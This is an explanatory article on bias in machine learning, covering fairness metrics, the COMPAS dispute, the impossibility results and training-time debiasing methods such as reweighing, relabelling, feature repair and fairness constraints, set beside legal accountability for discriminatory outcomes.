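# Bias in machine learning: changing how models are trained versus holding people accountable for discriminatory outcomes

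## What is a discriminatory outcome, and what are the two main responses to it?

Machine learning builds decision rules from records of past cases instead of having people write them by hand. Banks use such rules to screen loan applications, employers to shortlist candidates, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and public agencies to choose whose benefit claims to investigate. Some of these systems produce worse results for one social group than for another, which is what people usually mean by bias in machine learning. The examples in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) include a US health-care algorithm that passed over Black patients who needed help because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and an Austrian employment-service algorithm that gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people.

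One response to discriminatory outcomes is to change how models learn. Another is to hold people and organisations accountable for what the models do. Both need a definition of when a difference between groups counts as discriminatory, and there are several conflicting definitions.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, usually two, such as "repay" and "default" or "hire" and "reject". To build one, a developer collects past cases. Each case has features, which are the facts available at the time of the decision (such as qualifications and years of experience), and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model should predict. A learning algorithm then searches a family of functions for the one whose outputs are closest to the labels. A loss function assigns a penalty to each error, and the algorithm trains the model by adjusting its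 parameters to make the average penalty over all the past cases as small as it can.

A machine learning model usually produces a score, which estimates the probability that a person with given features has a particular outcome. The score becomes a decision once someone picks a cut-off. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, show that if wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the best cut-off is a probability of one half. If wrongly accepting someone is worse, the cut-off should be higher. Two organisations can therefore use the same score to make quite different decisions.

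Nothing in this procedure refers to fairness. The average penalty counts every person equally, so a large group influences the result more than a small one. The algorithm also treats the labels as correct. If recruiters used to reject good candidates from one group, the model that best reproduces their choices rejects them too.

Deleting protected attributes from the data rarely prevents discriminatory outcomes, because a model can still use proxies, which are other inputs correlated with those attributes. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or nationality, on which discrimination law restricts unequal treatment. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together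 allow a good guess. A model trained without the protected attribute can therefore make essentially the same decisions as one trained with it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these proxies "redundant encodings" and dismiss "fairness through unawareness", the approach of ignoring protected attributes, as ineffective because of them.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

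US employment law has two theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The National Law Review defines disparate treatment as intentional, meaning that an employer treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, and it can be unlawful even without proof of intent. European law has a similar concept called "indirect discrimination". A hiring model that took race as an input would raise the issue of disparate treatment, while one that did not use race but relied on proxies for it would raise the issue of disparate impact.

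Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test. Neither requirement had a significant relation to doing the job well, and both screened out Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, recounts this history to argue for a much narrower reading, in which disparate impact is only a means of detecting hidden intent.

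The two theories can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters outscored others. The department threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was disparate treatment, since the department had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. A developer who uses race to shrink a racial gap in a model's decisions faces a similar problem.

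### Measuring a gap: 200 applicants

Suppose an employer has records of 100 past job applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Recruiters marked 60 applicants in group A and 30 in group B as "hire". These marks are the labels. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted, which is 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

A model that reproduces the recruiters' marks perfectly selects 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.5. In the US, the EEOC (1978), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. With 60 selected from group A, the threshold for group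 B is 48, so the model's 30 falls below it.

This is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In this example, chance is an implausible explanation because a 30-point difference between two groups of 100 is more than four standard errors. The ratio of 0.5 is evidence of an impact, but it does not establish that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify the practice. The rule's future is in doubt because the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026, and the National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind them. Title VII and its disparate-impact framework stayed in force.

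One measure that machine learning researchers use is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. The perfect model fails it because it selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B. To satisfy it while still selecting 90 people, the employer would have to take 45 from each group, rejecting 15 people in group A whom the recruiters had marked "hire" and accepting 15 in group B whom they had not.

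Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. It permits an employer to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages selected match. And where base rates differ, it rules out even a perfectly accurate model. The strength of the second objection depends on whether the recruiters' marks, which serve as the labels, are a sound record of who could do the job. If they are, departing from them means rejecting some people who could do the job or selecting some who couldn't. But if the recruiters undervalued group B, a model that agrees with them perfectly will repeat their mistake.

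In place of demographic parity, Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds. It requires two rates to match across groups:

- The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly picks out.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly picks out.

The perfect model satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, but it fails demographic parity.

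Real models make errors. Suppose that, in each group, a model selects 70% of the applicants the recruiters marked "hire", and that 80% of the applicants it selects were marked "hire". The fractions in the table are averages over many such pools of applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Marked "hire" | 60 | 30 |
| Selected by the model | 52.5 | 26.25 |
| Selected correctly | 42 | 21 |
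| Selected wrongly | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 7.5% |

The false discovery rate is the share of selected people whom the model selected wrongly, which is 10.5 out of 52.5 in group A and 5.25 out of 26.25 in group B. Its complement, here 80%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). The false positive rate instead divides the number of wrongly selected people by everyone who did not have the outcome, which is 40 people in group A and 70 in group B. The false positive share divides that same number by the whole group, giving 10.5% in group A and 5.25% in group B. These names are easy to mix up, and published disputes about bias have depended on the difference between the measures.

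The effect of a false positive also depends on what the model predicts. In hiring, it helps the applicant, but when a model predicts crime or fraud, it puts an innocent person under suspicion.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known of those disputes began in May 2016, when the US investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. COMPAS is a set of scores that estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, a company, sold it, and courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions. The scores draw on 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not among the questions, but they cover such things as whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it was difficult to build a score without items that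 can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that omitting them reduces accuracy.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched names and birth dates to court records and counted as a reoffender anyone with a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as a flag for higher risk. Their published counts give these rates:

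| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica based its case mainly on false positive rates. Among people who stayed out of trouble, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Northpointe replied that the scores were right about equally often for both groups, around 60% of the time, and that a test with that property could not be biased. In the terms used above, Northpointe was pointing to similar PPVs for the two groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a separate rejoinder, accused ProPublica of faulty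 statistics and concluded that it had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reran ProPublica's comparison on the same data and found unequal error rates across the range of possible cut-offs, including the stricter one preferred by critics who thought ProPublica had set the bar for "higher risk" too low. She also confirmed Northpointe's side of the argument, finding that the flags were about equally reliable for both groups at any cut-off of 4 or more.

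ProPublica also found, using a regression, that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the regression could control only for what was in the reporters' data. The score also used answers about schooling, work and friends, which may explain the difference. Whether a court should use those answers is a fair but separate question.

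### Why both sides had their numbers right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are mathematically related. For a group of *N* people, *p* is the base rate, TPR is the true positive rate, and FPR is the false positive rate.

1. The number of people with the outcome is *pN*, so the model correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them.
2. Among the people it flags, wrong and right flags stand in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
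3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome.

*N* cancels, which leaves

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

For the 200 applicants, with a PPV of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups, the false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 26%, for group A and (0.3/0.7) × 0.25 × 0.7, or 7.5%, for group B. This gap comes entirely from the base rates, since the model is equally reliable for both groups and equally good at finding the people marked "hire".

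The same calculation applies to COMPAS. Suppose its flags had been as reliable for white defendants as for black defendants and had caught the same share of reoffenders. White defendants had a base rate of 39%, so their false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants. No adjustment to COMPAS could therefore have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe while the base rates in the data differed and its predictions were imperfect.

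Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
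- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning the features settle every case with certainty. They can come close to holding together only if the data come close to one of those two situations. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to an algorithm.

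Someone therefore has to choose, and there are reasons on each side. A judge who reads a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that otherwise the judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being flagged anyway. Nathan Srebro, one of the researchers who proposed equalized odds, told ProPublica that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The usual reply, which Barocas and colleagues take seriously, is that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to match makes the predictions worse for some group than they need to be.

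Chouldechova tried the other choice on the Broward County data by reinterpreting the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The share of flags that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so a flag was no longer about equally reliable for the two groups.

All of these measures except demographic parity assume that the recorded outcome is correct. In the COMPAS data, that outcome is a new arrest, which depends on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. If arrests overstate offending in one group, the base rates, error rates and PPV are all wrong. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The measures describe a gap exactly, but calling it discriminatory also requires judging whether the recorded outcome is sound,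 which errors matter most, and what could justify the difference.

### The two responses

A training-time intervention is a change to the training data or algorithm made to reduce a disparity between groups. Many people call this "debiasing", though reducing a disparity doesn't necessarily remove all bias. A developer might give some past applicants more weight than others, or correct labels that look wrong, and then train the model as usual. Or the developer might add a penalty to the loss function that grows with the disparity. In either case, the developer first picks a measure, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, and usually needs to know each person's protected attribute to compute it. Post-processing instead adjusts the finished model's outputs, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds together with a post-processing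 method for achieving it, and Chouldechova's reinterpretation of the COMPAS scores was an adjustment of this kind.

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The actor may be the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. Northpointe developed COMPAS, and the courts and agencies that bought the scores were the deployers. The body may be a court, a regulator or a legislature. It can order a bias audit, which measures outcomes by group for someone outside the team that built the system. It can also award redress, issue a fine or have the system withdrawn, all without knowing how to train a better model. Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, obtained modest redress. A judge who had seen his high COMPAS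 scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and gave him two years in prison. On appeal, Zilly's lawyer called Brennan, who testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months. ProPublica could publish its findings about Broward County but could not make the county respond, and officials there said they had not changed how they used the scores.

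## How can changing the training data reduce a disparity?

The simplest change to the training data is to delete the protected attribute. It usually fails because the proxies stay behind. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on four public datasets, once with the protected attribute and once without it. Each time they measured the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points:

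| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| US census income | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| US communities and crime | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.9 | 17.9 |

In the US census data, the protected attribute is sex and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Deleting sex did not reduce the gap, which is unsurprising because another column records whether a person is a "husband" or a "wife". Deletion reduced the gap in the Dutch data, but 18 points remained. A developer can also delete the inputs most correlated with the attribute, one after another. This shrinks the gap but lowers accuracy, because those inputs also help predict the outcome.

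A developer can measure how much information about the group is left. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, train a model to predict the group from the other inputs and look at its balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives 50%. A short argument connects this number to the four-fifths rule. Any hiring rule doubles as a guess about group membership: guess A for everyone it selects and B for everyone it rejects. Suppose the rule selects a share β of group B and, in breach of the four-fifths rule, at least 1.25β of group A. The guess is then wrong for a share β of group B and for at most 1 − 1.25β of group A, so the balanced error rate is at most

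$$\frac{\beta + (1 - 1.25\beta)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

For the 200 applicants, the recruiters' own marks give an error rate of 35%, well below the limit of 46.25%. Conversely, if the best possible predictor of the group has an error rate above the limit, no model using those inputs can breach the rule at that selection rate. A certificate based on a weak predictor is unreliable, because the predictor can miss a pattern that a stronger hiring model later picks up. A certificate is also hard to obtain when an employer selects few people. With β at 2%, the limit is 49.75%, so the inputs would have to be almost useless for guessing the group.

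Researchers have tried to reduce disparities by changing how much each record counts, its label, its recorded group or its input values. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 341 studies on reducing bias. Of these, 123 changed the data before training, 212 changed the training itself and 56 adjusted the outputs (some did more than one).

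### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders's reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in the average penalty. If group and label were unrelated, the share of records with a given combination of the two would be the group's share multiplied by the label's share. The weight is this expected share divided by the actual share:

$$w(\text{group}, \text{label}) = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group}, \text{label})}$$

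Each group makes up half of the 200 applicants, and recruiters marked 45% of all applicants "hire", so the weights are:

| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, "hire" | 60 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Group A, "reject" | 40 | 0.275 | 0.20 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group B, "hire" | 30 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Group B, "reject" | 70 | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0.786 | 55 |

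Both groups now have a weighted hire rate of 45%. Training penalizes the model twice as heavily for rejecting a group B applicant whom the recruiters marked "hire" as for rejecting such an applicant from group A. For learning algorithms that cannot take weights, Kamiran and Calders get a similar effect by duplicating some records and dropping others until the counts match the last column.

Reweighing is easy to apply, and the city of Amsterdam used it on a model for welfare applications. The developer needs to know each past applicant's group, but the finished model can assess new applicants without using theirs. Kamiran and Calders wanted this property because an organisation may be held legally responsible for a rule that uses the protected attribute, even to cancel out earlier discrimination.

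The guarantee, however, covers the weighted data and not the model. Suppose the only input is whether an applicant has a degree, and the records look like this:

| | A, "hire" | A, "reject" | B, "hire" | B, "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 54 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| No degree | 6 | 24 | 10 | 60 |

Without weights, 74% of applicants with a degree and 16% of those without one have the label "hire". With weights, the figures are 70% and 20%. In both cases, a model with a cut-off of one half selects everyone with a degree, 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, so the weights don't change any decisions. The gap of 40 points is wider than the 30-point gap in the recruiters' marks. Reweighing removed the link between group and label, but degrees still predict the label and group A still has more of them.

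The weights can also fail to reduce the disparity if the model is flexible enough to fit every training label exactly. It then makes no errors for the weights to act on, and it selects 60 people from group A and 30 from group B as before. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) states as a lemma that a model that makes no errors has the same disparity as its training data, while the disparity of an imperfect model is independent of the data's disparity. An imperfect model can therefore have a disparity even when its training data has none.

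In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), Saini, Hernandez and colleagues searched for weights instead of calculating them with a formula. They started with 20 random sets of weights, trained a model with each, and recombined the sets that did best on predictive performance and fairness together, repeating this for 50 generations. When the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights gave significantly better trade-offs than both the formula's weights and equal weights on 10 of 11 datasets. They did so on only two datasets when the fairness goal was instead to equalise false negative rates.

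Across all the datasets, the reweighing formula's weights did not do significantly better than equal weights. That is not a strong result for such a widely used method, even though the scoring partly explains it. The researchers' measure gives higher scores for a wide range of trade-offs, which a search over many sets of weights naturally produces and a single fixed set does not.

Saini and colleagues also give a small example of how a search for demographic parity can reward levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the other. A model rejects both people in group A and accepts three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from group A but only one person from group B. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy is unchanged.

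### Changing the labels or the recorded group

Kamiran and Calders's relabelling method, which they call "massaging", is more intrusive. On the 200 applicants it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on the original records and use it to score every applicant.
2. Calculate how many pairs of labels to change. This is the gap multiplied by both group sizes and divided by the total, or 0.3 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15.
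3. Among the people in group B marked "reject", change the 15 with the highest scores to "hire". Among the people in group A marked "hire", change the 15 with the lowest scores to "reject".
4. Train the final model on the altered records.

Each group now has 45 people marked "hire", and the total is still 90. The method relabels borderline cases because a different label is most plausible for them and reduces accuracy least. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as giving such people "the benefit of the doubt". Rounding can overcorrect in tiny datasets. In the chapter's ten-person example, the formula calls for 1.4 changes, which is rounded up to 2. One group's rate of favourable labels then falls from 5 in 6 to 3 in 6 while the other's rises from 1 in 4 to 3 in 4, so the gap now favours the second group.

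Unlike reweighing, relabelling equalises the selection rates of a model that fits its training labels perfectly. But 30 of the 200 labels now differ from the recruiters' original marks, so such a model agrees with those marks only 85% of the time. Kamiran and Calders proved that no smaller loss of accuracy is possible if the starting point is a perfect model and the number of people selected stays the same. With two groups of equal size, accuracy falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point the gap narrows.

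An imperfect model can lose less accuracy than a perfect one for the same reduction in disparity, because it would have got many of the borderline cases wrong anyway. In the US census data, a version of resampling that concentrates on borderline records cut a decision tree's gap from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Accuracy here means agreement with the original labels, and Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the old decisions were discriminatory.

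More seriously, nobody re-examines the people whose labels change. The scores in step 1 come from a model trained on the same recruiters' marks, so the people the recruiters wronged most may score too low to have their labels changed.

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, leave the labels alone and change the recorded group. Their method, correlation tuning, takes randomly chosen records from the favoured group that have the favourable label and rewrites them as belonging to the other group. The right number *k* is the one at which group and label are no longer correlated. For the 200 applicants, this means solving

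$$(60 - k) \times 70 = 40 \times (30 + k)$$

which gives *k* ≈ 27. After 27 successful applicants from group A become members of group B on paper, the hire rate is 33 out of 73 in group A and 57 out of 127 in group B, or about 45% in each. Because proxies can keep a gap open even then, a second version tries different values of *k* and keeps the one that scores best on a mixture of accuracy and fairness measures. With logistic regression on US census income data, this version doubled the true positive rate for women from 18% to 36% and cut the gap in favourable predictions from 17 points to 6, while accuracy slipped from 82% to 81%.

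These results are good, but they depend on the model taking the protected attribute as an input. Nothing else in the data changes, so a model trained without that attribute would be the same as before. The model in effect learns to give a bonus for belonging to group B. In the US, an employer who used such a model would face the disparate-treatment problem that reweighing and relabelling avoid at the time of decision.

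### Transforming the features

Feldman and colleagues repair the proxies themselves by replacing each person's value on an input with one that depends only on the person's rank within their own group. In their example, which uses invented test scores, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores lie halfway between the two distributions, with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625.

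After a full repair, the input has the same distribution in both groups, so it doesn't reveal which group a person belongs to. A single cut-off on it selects equal shares of each group. The repair keeps the order of people within each group, so an employer can still pick the stronger candidates. But it changes each input separately, and a combination of inputs can still reveal the group. For example, if two repaired inputs rise together in group A but move in opposite directions in group B, the pair is strong evidence of a person's group even though neither input is informative alone.

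The repair also erases every difference between the groups' averages, including any that reflect a real difference in what the employer needs to predict. Feldman and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy, so they offer a partial repair that moves each value only some of the way. A half repair changes the man's 500 to 562.5. Inputs without a natural order, such as occupation, have no ranks to preserve, and the researchers dropped them from their experiments.

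Repairing a new applicant's score also requires knowing their group. A woman with a raw score of 500 is half a standard deviation below the women's average, so her repaired score is 437.5, whereas a man with the same raw score gets 625. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, strict parity between groups often requires treating similar individuals differently. Whether this different treatment is unfair depends on why the groups' scores differ. If the test understates men's ability, the man with 500 may well be the stronger candidate.

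### Representations that hide the group

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, let an algorithm find the transformation. They describe each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are artificial people placed among the real ones. The closer a person is to a prototype, the higher the probability that the person maps to it, and these probabilities replace the original inputs. The algorithm positions the prototypes by minimising a weighted sum of three penalties:

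$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

*L<sub>z</sub>* is the difference between the groups' average probabilities of mapping to each prototype. *L<sub>x</sub>* is the error in reconstructing the inputs from the prototypes, and *L<sub>y</sub>* is the error in predicting the label. The developer decides how much information to give up for parity by choosing the three *A*s.

Each prototype has a number between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted score is the average of those numbers, weighted by the person's probability for each prototype. This guarantees that two groups with the same average probability for every prototype also have the same average score. Equal average scores can still lead to unequal decisions. If everyone in group A scores 0.45, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0, the averages match, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects nobody from group A and half of group B. The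 guarantee is also only as exact as the match between the groups' average probabilities, which the algorithm achieves on the training data but which may not hold for new people.

Zemel and colleagues envisaged an impartial party building the representation and a vendor who cared only about accuracy having to work from it. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* for third parties whose aims are not known in advance. They train the representation against an adversary, a second model that tries to predict a person's group from it, with different adversarial objectives for demographic parity and equalized odds. Under either approach, a rejected applicant would struggle to get an explanation, because the inputs to the decision are no longer facts such as qualifications or years of experience.

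### Collecting more data

All of these methods rework the records that a developer already has. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that developers should often collect more instead, particularly in fields such as medicine, where making predictions worse for anyone is hard to justify. They look at gaps in error rates, not in selection rates, and split each group's average error into three parts:

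- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs, because something relevant is missing from them.
- Bias, in its statistical sense, is the error that comes from a type of model that cannot fit the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.
- Variance is the error that comes from having a limited sample, so that a different set of records would have produced a different model.

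The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

$$\left| (N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1) \right|$$

where *N*, *B* and *V* are each group's noise, bias and variance. (For yes-or-no predictions the terms include correction factors, because instability sometimes helps where the usual prediction is wrong.) Each part has its own remedy. Extra rows reduce variance, especially extra rows from a group with few records. A more flexible model reduces bias. Only extra features can reduce noise.

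If noise differs between the groups, a model can close the gap in error rates without new information only by making predictions for at least one group less accurate than they could be. For example, if the best possible model is wrong about 10% of group A and 25% of group B, equalizing the error rates without better information about group B means being wrong about at least 25% of group A.

A developer can find out whether more records would help by training on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that these curves fall towards a floor roughly as *αn*<sup>−*β*</sup> + *δ*, where *n* is the number of records and *δ* is the floor. More records should eventually close the gap if the two groups have the same floor. Otherwise, the developer needs new features or a different type of model.

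On US census income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Based on the fitted curves, gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would probably remain even with unlimited data. To see which additional features might help, the researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, so it might be worth collecting a finer breakdown of managerial jobs.

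Small groups do not always have the highest error rates. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 71%. The differences were larger within some diagnoses. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In a third test, on book reviews, the curves suggested that adding reviews of books by women could eliminate the gap in prediction error between male and female authors. The curves extrapolate from subsamples of existing data, however, and the researchers did not collect the additional reviews or measure new features.

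Collecting more data also cannot correct bad labels, a problem that Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside. If the recruiters' marks are unsound, the employer would do better to predict something else, such as later job performance, than to collect more marks.

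## How can changing the training algorithm reduce a disparity?

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can neglect a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark from photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so misclassifying all of them would have raised the average error by less than one percentage point. The network correctly classified 94.8% of new photographs overall, but only 41.1% for the combination of hair colour and sex, out of four, on which it did worst.

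A developer who wants a different result can leave the data alone and change what the algorithm minimises.

### Penalties for disparity

The simplest change is to add a second term to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error} + \lambda \times \text{disparity}$$

The developer chooses λ, a number that sets how much error to accept for a given reduction in the disparity. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

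If the model is flexible enough to reproduce the recruiters' marks for the same 200 applicants exactly, its error is 0 and the gap in selection rates is 0.3. Each decision changed to narrow the gap adds 1/200 to the error and takes 1/100 off the gap, which lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.5. The penalty therefore has no effect below that value and closes the gap completely above it. Less accurate models respond more gradually, because they have borderline cases that they can decide differently with little added error.

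The formula doesn't specify which group's decisions should change to reach parity. The algorithm could close the gap by selecting 30 more people from group B, by rejecting 30 more from group A, or by selecting 15 more from B and rejecting 15 more from A. All three produce 30 errors and a total loss of 0.15, but the second is pure levelling down, since it makes group A worse off without selecting anyone else from group B.

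Most training algorithms adjust parameters in small steps and need a penalty that changes smoothly, so developers usually apply the penalty to scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Because equal average scores can still lead to unequal decisions, *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses distance covariance, a statistic that is zero only if the scores and the protected attributes are independent. It also works for attributes such as age that do not divide people into a few groups.

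They tried it on the COMPAS data with sex, ethnicity and age as protected attributes, and measured the share of variation in predicted risk that came from differences between subgroup averages. With one version of the penalty, that share fell from 34% at λ = 0 to 22% at λ = 10 and 9% at λ = 80, while prediction error rose gradually. They chose λ = 25 for the final test, where the share was 9%, compared with 25% without a penalty, and accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2%.

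Lee and colleagues call their choice of λ = 25 arbitrary, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer that value. The same λ can have a different effect with another dataset or measure of disparity. A very large λ can produce a useless model that satisfies demographic parity by giving everyone the same prediction.

As with reweighing, the finished model does not need the protected attributes as inputs. EU law bars insurers from using sex to set prices, so Lee and colleagues, working with 100,000 motor insurance policies, used sex and region only in the penalty and not as model inputs. The share of variation in predicted claims that came from differences between subgroups fell from 8% to under 1%, with a slight loss of accuracy.

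### Constraints and the reductions method

With a penalty, the developer sets λ and then finds out how large a gap remains. A constraint works the other way round: the developer sets the largest acceptable gap, and the algorithm looks for the most accurate model within that limit. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with existing software, by reducing the problem to a series of ordinary classification problems in which some errors count for more than others. They describe the procedure as a game between a learner, who wants low costs, and a second player, who sets a price on violating the constraint:

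1. The learner trains a model at the current price, which starts at zero.
2. The price-setter measures the disparity in that model's decisions, raising the price if it exceeds the limit and lowering it if it does not.
3. The new price changes the cost of selecting people from each group, and the learner trains again with the new costs.
4. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by choosing differently.

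Suppose the constraint is demographic parity, and the price for the 200 applicants has reached 0.2. Because the two groups are the same size, this adds 0.2 to the cost of selecting anyone from group A and takes 0.2 off the cost of selecting anyone from group B. Rejecting a group A applicant marked "hire" still costs 1, but selecting that applicant now costs 0.2 instead of nothing, so the rejection is only 0.8 worse. The cost of each error, compared with the decision that matches the recruiters' mark, becomes:

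| | Rejecting someone marked "hire" | Selecting someone marked "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Group B | 1.2 | 0.8 |

These weights apply to records, as in reweighing, but they keep changing until the model's decisions meet the limit, whereas reweighing calculates its weights once from the data.

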